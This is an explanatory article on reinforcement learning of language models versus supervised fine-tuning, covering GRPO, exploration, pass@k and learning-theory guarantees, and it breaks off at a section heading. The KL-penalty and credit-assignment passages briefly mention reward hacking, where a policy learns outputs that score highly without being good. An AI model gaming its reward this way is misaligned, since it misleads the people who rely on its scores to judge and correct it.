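# Why reinforcement learning is less well understood than supervised training, and what exploration does in reinforcement learning of language models

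## How do supervised training and reinforcement learning change a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next at each point in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or solve problems reliably. The second phase, post-training, takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers and raises their probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes attempts that scored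 well more probable.

Reinforcement learning first entered large-scale language model training in 2022, when OpenAI used it to fit InstructGPT to human preferences (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Two later releases made it central to training models to reason. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, reported that accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a base model by rewarding correct final answers, without any supervised fine-tuning, and the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reinforcement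 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check such as a known answer or a test suite supplies the score, has since become the standard way to train models that reason at length before answering.

Researchers know a good deal about what supervised training will do with a given dataset, but they have much less theory to predict what a model will find when it generates its own data during reinforcement learning. Much of the uncertainty is about exploration, meaning how varied the model's attempts are and whether reinforcement learning makes them more or less varied.

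### The two updates

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a model that gives a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ to each possible next token $y_t$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. In reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy, each token is an action, and one complete attempt, including the reasoning and the final answer, is a rollout.

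Supervised fine-tuning takes an example answer of $T$ tokens and lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The loss is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. Pre-training uses the same loss, with ordinary text instead of example answers. The loss has one term for each token, so a thousand-token example provides a thousand separate corrections.

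A policy gradient has no example to copy. The model draws an answer $y$, the scorer returns a reward $R$, and the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable, and $\eta$ is the step size. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the model's usual score. The update makes an answer more probable if it scores above $b$ and less probable if it scores below. Subtracting $b$ also makes the update less noisy.

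This update differs from the supervised one only in the factor $(R-b)$ and the source of $y$. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) builds on this similarity, describing each training method by the source of its data and a coefficient that multiplies each token's gradient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the model itself. Shao and colleagues replaced that network with a comparison. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

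$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage is positive for a rollout that scored above its group's average and negative for one that scored below it. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on one scale. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. When every rollout in a group earns the same score, every advantage is zero, so the prompt uses compute but contributes nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

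GRPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that drew it. For each token GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where clip holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a token has moved past the limit in the favoured direction, pushing it further brings no gain. On the first update after sampling $\rho$ equals 1, and the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with $A_i$ in place of $R-b$.

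### One prompt, worked by hand

Suppose the prompt asks a model to solve a quadratic equation, and the model's first token determines which method it uses. The model factors the equation with probability 0.5, completes the square with probability 0.2, and guesses with probability 0.3. Factoring and completing the square always lead to the right answer, and guessing never does.

A language model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how one gradient step changes the logits. If the model drew token $v$ with advantage $A$, the logit of $v$ changes by $\eta A(1-p_v)$, and the logit of every other token $u$ changes by $-\eta A p_u$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability before the step. SFT follows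 the same rule with $A = 1$ and the demonstrated token in place of the drawn one. Setting $\eta = 1$, which is far larger than anyone would use in training, makes the changes easy to see.

If the demonstration completes the square, SFT raises the logit of that method by 0.8 and lowers the logits of factoring and guessing by 0.5 and 0.3. Factoring's logit falls the most, even though factoring is also correct, because the model gave it the highest probability. The demonstration shows that completing the square is wanted, but not whether another method would have worked.

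For the policy gradient, suppose the model samples four rollouts: two that factor, one that completes the square and one that guesses. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.577 and the wrong one gets −1.732. The terms in $p_u$ cancel when averaged over the group, because the advantages sum to zero. This leaves a change of +0.289 for factoring, which appeared twice, +0.144 for completing the square and −0.433 for guessing.

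| Route | Before | After SFT on one demonstration | After one policy-gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring (correct) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Completing the square (correct) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Guessing (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Chance of a right answer | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The policy gradient used information that SFT never had, namely that guessing fails and factoring works. Factoring and completing the square earned the same reward, but factoring went from 2.5 times as probable as completing the square to 2.9 times, because the model had sampled it more often. A group of four rollouts will include no example of completing the square 41% of the time. If three of those rollouts factor and one guesses, the same arithmetic lowers the probability of completing the square from 0.20 to 0.17. This happens even though the method is correct and no rollout counted against it,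 because the update makes factoring more probable and the probabilities must sum to one.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) separates the training signal from correct rollouts from the signal from incorrect ones. Reinforcing correct rollouts resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no counterpart to pushing down incorrect ones. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when an update lowers the probability of a wrong token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to the probability they already hold, so the most probable alternative gains most.

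The example makes a large simplification by changing the logits for a single prompt directly. A real update changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a step taken on one equation also changes the model's behaviour on others.

### Who writes the data

In SFT, the answers come from human annotators or from a stronger model, which is called distillation. The dataset is fixed before training starts and doesn't change as the model does. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model generates the data, so each update changes what the next batch will contain. When an approach becomes more likely, the model samples it more often later, which gives it more chances to gain probability again, while an approach the model never samples earns no reward.

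*DeepSeekMath* includes an experiment that isolates part of this difference. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers in two ways. The offline version used answers from the initial model, while the online version used answers from the current model throughout training. The two performed similarly at first, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but the online version later did clearly better on both benchmarks. GRPO did better still, which the researchers attribute to its graded and negative coefficients. That comparison is less clean because the source of the scores changed too. GRPO used a learned reward model, while online fine-tuning used a plain answer check.

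DeepSeek skipped SFT when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the hypothesis, stated in *DeepSeek-R1*, that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what the model explores. The model reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to using SFT, alternating it with stages of reinforcement learning. Most practical systems also use both.

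### Feedback per token and feedback per attempt

An SFT example gives a target at every position, while an outcome reward gives one number for the whole attempt, usually 1 or 0. Working out which of several thousand tokens were responsible for that reward is the credit assignment problem. GRPO with an outcome reward simply gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a 2,000-token solution goes wrong at token 1,500, the update lowers the probability of the 1,499 correct tokens before the error as well as the error itself. If a solution contains two errors that cancel out, the update reinforces both. The method works to the extent that these accidents average out over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

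A process reward scores each intermediate step instead. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a reward model rates every step, the algorithm normalises the ratings across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the ratings from that point to the end. A late mistake still lowers the advantage of every earlier token, but tokens in good early steps also get credit for those steps. This variant beat outcome rewards in the paper's experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek still used no learned reward model when it trained R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the resources needed to retrain such a model and reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce outputs that score highly without being good. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all current methods still assign credit based on the full return of an attempt.

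Reward hacking is also behind another common ingredient, the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. At a given position it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_t)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began. GRPO subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from its objective, so that reward has to pay for distance. In the quadratic example the policy-gradient step moved the model by about 0.04, and the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, also 0.04, would turn that into a deduction of 0.0016. DeepSeek made the tether much looser for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001 and a fresh reference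 copy every 400 steps. Some later recipes, among them *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum*, drop the penalty entirely, and both give exploration as the reason.

### Three things called exploration

Exploration in training is how widely the model's attempts range while training is under way. It comes mostly from chance: the model samples each token from its distribution instead of always taking the most probable one. A temperature setting divides the logits before sampling, so that a higher temperature flattens the distribution and brings up rarer tokens. The usual gauge is entropy,

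$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With three routes the maximum is 1.10. The model in the quadratic example starts at 1.03, and the policy-gradient step takes it down to 0.94. The SFT step takes it up to 1.06, but only because the demonstration happened to favour the rarest route; repeated training on that one demonstration would drive entropy towards zero. Over long reinforcement learning runs entropy often falls so far that the model keeps repeating its favourite choices, which researchers call entropy collapse. Entropy is an imperfect gauge in any case. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can vary its tokens a great deal and still follow one high-level strategy throughout.

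Output diversity is how much a trained model's separate answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Exploration during training does not always lead to output diversity, because a model can use many approaches early in training and end up using only one.

Search within an answer happens when a model tries an idea, checks it and perhaps abandons it within one chain of reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to do this, trying a different approach when its current one was not working. DeepSeek saw similar behaviour emerge in R1-Zero during training. Its answers grew longer and came to include reflection and alternative solutions, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *o1 a technical primer*, argues that o1 has no separate search algorithm and that reinforcement learning trained the model to search in the text it writes. A model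 could work through three methods before choosing one, yet write the same long answer every time. It would search a great deal but have no output diversity. Evidence about one of these properties is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a fair amount of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning "explores more" comes from papers measuring different properties.

A common way to compare models across repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

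$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Averaged over several problems, pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while a second solves one of them 60% of the time and the other never. On a single attempt, the second model does better, averaging 30% against 10%. Given 32 attempts, the first model has a 97% chance of solving each problem, while the second almost always solves one and never the other, for an average of 50%. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of such a gap, finding that reinforcement learning improved the model's majority-vote answers but not its pass@k. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether the training adds any new ability.

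## What can learning theory guarantee for supervised learning but not for reinforcement learning?

Statistical learning theory studies how much data a learner needs to make good choices on new cases. It has a short, general answer for supervised learning, but every known answer for reinforcement learning depends on extra assumptions about the environment or the model, some of which are implausible for neural networks.

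### One dataset tests every predictor

Suppose a learner must choose from a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors, each of which assigns a label to every input. It receives $n$ labelled examples, independent draws from one source, and picks the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the standard guarantee for this rule:

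$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat f)\big] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{F}|}{n}}.$$

Here $L(f)$ is the error rate of $f$ on new examples, $\hat f$ is the predictor the learner picked, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The guarantee compares $\hat f$ with the best predictor in the class, so it holds even if every predictor in the class makes errors. Theorists call this the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting, where the class contains the true rule, the excess error can shrink faster, in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$. Neither rate depends on the number of possible inputs, which can be infinite.

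The proof is short. Take a single predictor. Its error rate on the $n$ examples is an average of $n$ independent outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that this average misses the true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up over the class, the probability that even one predictor's measured error is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2|\mathcal{F}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. That total falls below a chosen failure probability $\delta$ once

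$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

When every measurement is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the predictor with the lowest measured error has a true error within $2\varepsilon$ of the best predictor's. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 3,823 examples for a million predictors and 6,586 for a trillion.

The logarithm appears because one labelled example can be used to test every predictor. For example, a single picture labelled "cat" is enough to check a million predictors' guesses about it. A rollout shows the reward only for the actions the learner took, so it can only be used to test policies that would have taken the same actions. If a learner picks between two actions at random for $T$ steps, its rollout matches any given deterministic policy with probability $2^{-T}$. Running each policy separately avoids this problem, but the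 number of rollouts then grows with the number of policies instead of its logarithm.

### Three difficulties and a hidden reward

In the undated essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, the learning theorist Gene Li sorts the obstacles into generalisation, exploration and error amplification. Generalisation, which supervised learning also requires, means acting well in situations that never came up in training. Exploration is a problem because the learner gets data only about situations that its own actions reach. Error amplification means that small mistakes grow over the horizon $T$, the number of steps in one attempt. For a language model, $T$ is the number of tokens in its answer.

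In an example from Li's essay, a learner walks down a binary tree, going left or right at each of 20 steps, and ends at one of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the learner gets no signal on the way down. The learner chooses from $2^{20}$ policies, each a fixed sequence of moves. This class is about the same size as the class of a million predictors above, for which a few thousand labelled examples were enough.

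One demonstration shows the learner all 20 moves. A learner that guesses at random needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to find the rewarded leaf. One that never visits the same leaf twice needs about half as many, and no strategy can do better, because each failure rules out only that leaf. At the start, GRPO would do no better than random guessing. With 16 rollouts per group, about one group in 65,536 would contain the rewarded leaf, and the rest would contribute nothing to the update.

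The comparison favors supervised learning because somebody had to find the leaf before they could demonstrate the route. Supervised learning avoids the search only when another person or model has already done it. The difficulty of the search also depends on the reward coming only at the end. If each failed attempt revealed the first wrong turn, the learner would fix one move per failure. It would guess about half the moves correctly by chance, so it would reach the reward after roughly 11 attempts.

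### Knowing that the truth is in the class

In reinforcement learning, the number of samples needed for an agnostic guarantee often grows exponentially with the horizon, as the tree illustrates. Theorists therefore usually start by assuming realizability, meaning that the learner's class contains the truth. What counts as the truth depends on what the learner is trying to represent.

Model realizability means that the learner has a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments, each with its own state transitions and rewards, and that the true environment $M^\star$ is in $\mathcal{M}$. Value realizability means that the learner has a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of functions that score actions, and that $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the optimal value function $Q^\star$, where $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Policy realizability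 means that the learner has a class $\Pi$ of policies that contains an optimal policy $\pi^\star$. Model realizability is the strongest of these assumptions and policy realizability is the weakest, because a known environment determines its optimal value function, which in turn determines an optimal policy.

Realizability improves an existing guarantee in supervised learning, but even its strongest form doesn't produce one in reinforcement learning. Foster and Rakhlin present a result by Krishnamurthy and colleagues on regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with an optimal policy. For any number of states $S$ and any horizon $T$, there is a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ with two actions and $\log|\mathcal{M}| = \log S$ where every algorithm's regret over $n$ attempts grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\min\{S, 2^T\}\, n}$, until it reaches the trivial maximum of about $n$.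 In the tree example, suppose $\mathcal{M}$ contains one environment for each possible position of the reward. The true environment is then in the class, but the search still takes half a million attempts.

The problem remains even when the function to be learned is simple. Fitting a linear function of $d$ known features is one of the easiest tasks in supervised learning. But Weisz and colleagues, whose theorem Foster and Rakhlin also present, constructed reinforcement learning problems in which $Q^\star$ is exactly linear in known features and the learner still needs a number of attempts exponential in $d$ or $T$. Linearity would help the learner extrapolate from correct values of $Q^\star$, but in these problems obtaining even a few such values can take exponentially many attempts.

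### Coverability

A further assumption has to limit how many different situations the policies can lead to. Coverability is one such limit. Let $d^\pi_t(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The coverability coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi,\,t,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{\mu_t(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_t$ is any distribution over states and actions at step $t$. A small coefficient means that some single mixture of situations represents all of them adequately: no policy visits any situation more than $C_{\text{cov}}$ times as often as the mixture does. The learner doesn't have to know what this mixture is.

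A technical note, *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, gives an equivalent formula for $C_{\text{cov}}$ that is easier to calculate. For each step, the formula adds up the highest probability with which any policy reaches each state-action pair, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest of these sums. The last step of the tree has 1,048,576 possible moves, and for each move there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 1,048,576. When an attempt consists of a single decision from one starting state, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most the number of actions.

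Coverability can be small even when the number of states is very large. For example, a robot's camera might never record the same image twice, but if each image identifies one of 50 underlying positions and the robot has four actions, the coverability coefficient is at most 50 × 4 = 200.

### What the Decision-Estimation Coefficient settles

For a learner with a realizable class of models, theorists have come fairly close to a complete answer. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the Decision-Estimation Coefficient (DEC), which measures how hard a class of environments is to learn by acting in it. Write $f^M(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, $\pi_M$ for the best policy in $M$, and $\hat M$ for the learner's current estimate of its environment. Then

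$$\text{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M}, \hat M) = \min_{p}\,\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\Big[ f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - \gamma\, D_{\text{Hel}}^2\big(M(\pi), \hat M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The minimum is over probability distributions $p$ on policies, and the maximum is over environments, which gives the worst case for that choice of $p$. The first two terms are the reward the learner loses. The last term, a squared Hellinger distance, measures how much the observations would differ between $M$ and $\hat M$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. A low DEC means the learner can choose its policies so that, in any environment, it either does nearly as well as possible or sees evidence that its estimate $\hat M$ is wrong. If the DEC is high, then whatever policies the learner chooses, there is some environment where it does badly and learns almost nothing.

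In the tree, let $\hat M$ be an environment with no reward anywhere. The learner does best by spreading its attempts evenly over the leaves. Each attempt then finds the reward with probability $2^{-20}$, whichever leaf holds it, so the DEC is $1 - (1+2\gamma)/2^{20}$. Even at $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the DEC is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* proves a lower bound on regret in terms of the DEC and gives an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, whose regret matches that bound up to the error in estimating the environment. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, later strengthened the lower bound and removed restrictions on the algorithms it applied to. One large family of tractable problems has low Bellman rank $d$, which roughly means that the learner's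 prediction errors under new policies can vary in only $d$ independent ways. Foster and Rakhlin derive regret of order $T\sqrt{d\,n\log|\mathcal{M}|}$ for these problems, which again depends on the logarithm of the class size.

Even here, the upper bounds include a factor of $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ that the lower bounds do not. Estimation-to-Decisions also solves a min-max problem over the whole class at every round, and for some classes that are learnable from few attempts, no efficient algorithm exists under standard complexity assumptions. The class of models can also be far larger than the class of value functions it produces, because many environments share the same $Q^\star$. For a learner that represents only values, a guarantee in terms of $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$ would therefore be preferable, but the value-based versions that Foster and Rakhlin obtain from the DEC have regret growing as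 $n^{3/4}$, which is worse than $\sqrt{n}$.

### Bellman completeness

Value-based methods depend on a consistency condition. For any candidate value function $q$, define its Bellman backup as

$$(\mathcal{B}q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} q(s',a')\big],$$

which is the immediate reward plus the best value that $q$ assigns at the next state $s'$. The optimal value function satisfies $Q^\star = \mathcal{B}Q^\star$, so a learner can look for a $q$ that agrees with its own backup. Every estimate then depends on the estimates one step later, and an error near the end of an attempt affects all the steps before it.

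Measuring the disagreement is harder than it looks, because a learner in a random environment sees only one next state each time. The average squared difference between $q(s,a)$ and the sampled target $r + \max_{a'} q(s',a')$ equals the squared disagreement the learner wants, plus the variance of the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(s,a) - r - \max_{a'} q(s',a')\big)^2\Big] = \big(q(s,a) - (\mathcal{B}q)(s,a)\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(r + \max_{a'} q(s',a')\big).$$

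The variance differs between candidates. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to one of two states with equal probability. A candidate that assigns 0.5 to the action and 0 and 1 to the two states is consistent, but its measured error is 0.25. Another candidate assigns 0.7 to the action and 0.5 to both states. It is inconsistent, but its measured error is only 0.04, so the learner picks the wrong candidate. Sampling two independent next states from the same starting point would solve this, hence the name "double-sampling problem".

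Bellman completeness offers another way out. A class is Bellman complete if the backup of every function in the class is also in the class:

$$q \in \mathcal{Q} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathcal{B}q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

The learner can then fit the sampled targets with the best function in $\mathcal{Q}$ and subtract the remaining error as an estimate of the variance. If the backup lies outside the class, the subtraction is wrong. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the algorithm then has to project each backup onto the nearest function it can represent, and that these projection errors build up over the horizon. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that low coverability is enough when completeness holds. Its algorithm, GOLF, keeps every value function still consistent with the data and acts on the most optimistic one.

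Completeness is an odd assumption, though, because enlarging the class can break it. Take an environment with two states in a row, one action in each, and a final reward of 1. A class with a single function, which assigns both states a value of 1, is complete. Now add a function that assigns 1 to the first state and 0.6 to the second. Its backup assigns 0.6 to the first state, and no function in the class does, so the class is no longer complete even though it still contains the true value function. Realizability can't fail this way, since adding functions never removes the correct one. Li makes the same objection in *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, noting that in practice engineers routinely make networks much larger and do not expect training to break.

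Completeness holds automatically in some settings. For instance, if the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features, the backup of any function is also linear in those features. But according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, one can rarely verify completeness in advance for a given function class and environment.

### Policy completeness

Policy gradients, the methods that dominate language model training, adjust a policy directly. The corresponding assumption for a class of policies is policy completeness. For a policy $\pi$, let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the reward to expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The class $\Pi$ is policy complete if, for every $\pi \in \Pi$ and every step $t$,

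$$\big(s \mapsto \arg\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big) \in \Pi_t,$$

where $\Pi_t$ contains the rules for step $t$ that appear in $\Pi$. In words, whatever policy the learner will follow later, the best action to take now is one that the class can represent.

Policy Search by Dynamic Programming learns a rule for the last step, then a rule for the step before it given the rule just learned, and so on back to the start. If the class of rules can't represent the best response at some step, the algorithm learns a worse one and then fits every earlier rule to it. The algorithm also needs to be given a distribution $\mu$ of situations from which to start rollouts. Theorists measure the quality of $\mu$ by its concentrability $C_{\text{conc}}$, which is the coverability ratio for that $\mu$ instead of for the best possible distribution.

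The starting distribution is necessary. Li reports that a learner with only a class of policies cannot achieve a guarantee that scales with coverability, even with access to a simulator, and summarizes this as policy-based methods being unable to explore. The guarantee instead scales with the largest coverability the policies could have in any environment, which Li calls spanning capacity. Spanning capacity is $2^{20}$ for the class of all sequences of 20 binary moves, but only 21 for policies that depart from a default action in a single state. Foster and Rakhlin similarly conclude that the known guarantees for policy gradients require training data that already reaches the relevant states, and that little is known about exploration with these methods outside small or linear problems.

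### Two open problems

Li's essay asks whether the completeness assumptions are really necessary. Both of his problems keep realizability and drop completeness.

In the value-based problem, an online learner has a class $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains $Q^\star$. Can it find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal using a number of attempts polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$, $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$, the number of actions, $T$ and $1/\varepsilon$? In the policy-based problem, the learner has a starting distribution $\mu$ and a class $\Pi$ that contains $\pi^\star$, and the number of attempts must be polynomial in $C_{\text{conc}}$, $\log|\Pi|$, the number of actions, $T$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Li suspects that the answer to the policy-based problem is no, and he reports that the researchers who formally stated the value-based problem conjecture the same answer there.

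*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) solves an easier version of the value-based problem, in which the learner can return to any state it has visited and try again. The learner can therefore sample many next states from the same state and action and estimate the backup directly, so it no longer needs completeness to correct for variance. Coverability and $Q^\star \in \mathcal{Q}$ are then enough, although the algorithm is computationally inefficient. As practical evidence that resets are valuable, the paper cites Go-Explore, which used them to beat other agents by a wide margin on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration.

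The result bears on language models because generating text is easier than the general case in two ways. The next state is just the existing text plus the chosen token, so there is no random next state to average over, and software can restart generation from any saved prefix. An agent working on a live website usually can't count on either. Even with resets, the number of possible answers multiplies with every token, so for single-answer reasoning problems the harder obstacle is finding a rewarded answer at all.

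Model realizability with low coverability already permits learning with a number of samples that depends on $\log|\mathcal{M}|$. Li therefore estimates that a negative answer to the value-based problem would need a counterexample with about $2^{2^T}$ environments that share only about $2^T$ optimal value functions, and he knows of no such construction. For the policy-based problem, *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Li wrote with Akshay Krishnamurthy and Ayush Sekhari, rules out a positive answer in the agnostic setting. It also shows that Policy Search by Dynamic Programming and one other standard algorithm can fail under realizability alone. Li notes that a trivial algorithm solves the example used to show this, so the second result doesn't settle whether learning is possible under realizability in general.

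Neither problem appears to have been solved since. The closest new result is about offline learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and can't act. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that realizability and Bellman completeness together are not enough when the data covers the optimal policy but not every alternative.

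In their example, one of two opening actions leads to a group of states where the safe choice is known, and the other leads to a group where the learner can't identify the best choice from the data. The groups are so large that the dataset rarely contains the same intermediate state twice, so the learner can't tell which action leads to which group. Even with only four candidate value functions, it can't determine which policy is safe. An online learner could try both opening actions, so the result leaves Li's value-based problem open.

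Other recent work still relies on completeness. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) assumes it when relating a value-based DEC to coverability. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) assumes both completeness and coverability for its guarantees.

### Supervised deep learning is not well explained either

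The supervised guarantee at the start of this section is a theorem, but it explains little about the networks people actually train. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten categories. Ordinary image networks still learned to reproduce every training label. With the real labels, the same networks generalise well to new images.

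A class that could fit every possible labelling of those images would contain at least $10^{50{,}000}$ predictors, a number whose natural logarithm is about 115,000. With $n = 50{,}000$, the formula above gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.07$. The bound then allows the true error rate to differ from the measured one by more than 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. More refined classical measures, such as Rademacher complexity, also give bounds that rule out nothing when they measure what a network could fit instead of what it learns from real data.

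So the gap between the two kinds of training is one of degree, and neither has a satisfactory general theory of why large networks work. Supervised learning keeps a practical advantage because the same labelled data can test any number of models. With 10,000 held-out examples, a developer can measure one network's error rate to within 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence, whatever the network's size, and then reuse the examples to test another network. A developer can measure a policy's success rate just as accurately from fresh rollouts, but those rollouts may be of very little use for evaluating a policy that behaves differently.

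Answering a prompt can be treated as a single decision, which has a well-developed theory, but this doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to find a rewarded answer. Foster and Rakhlin call language models a simple decision problem for this reason, and they describe the theory as essentially complete for contextual bandits, where a learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. Companies have deployed the resulting algorithms widely. When a whole answer counts as one action, the tree becomes a single choice among 1,048,576 actions, and finding the one that earns the reward takes just as many attempts as before.

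A better reason for caution is that the impossibility results describe the worst environment in a class. Li's tree is hard because a near miss looks like any other failure and the learner starts with no preference among the leaves. A pretrained model that chose the right branch nine times out of ten at each fork would reach the reward in about eight attempts. Foster and Rakhlin concede that provably efficient exploration algorithms for reinforcement learning have not entered practice in a robust form. They suggest that learning from scratch in an unknown environment may be too hard a problem, and that pretrained models are the most important way so far of making it easier.

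## How much does a model learn from one reward, and how do the gains grow with compute?

Pre-training shortens the search for a rewarded answer, but each attempt still gives the model very little to learn from. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however many tokens the model generated. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The philosopher Toby Ord works out what this means for large training runs in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

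### Bits per token and bits per rollout

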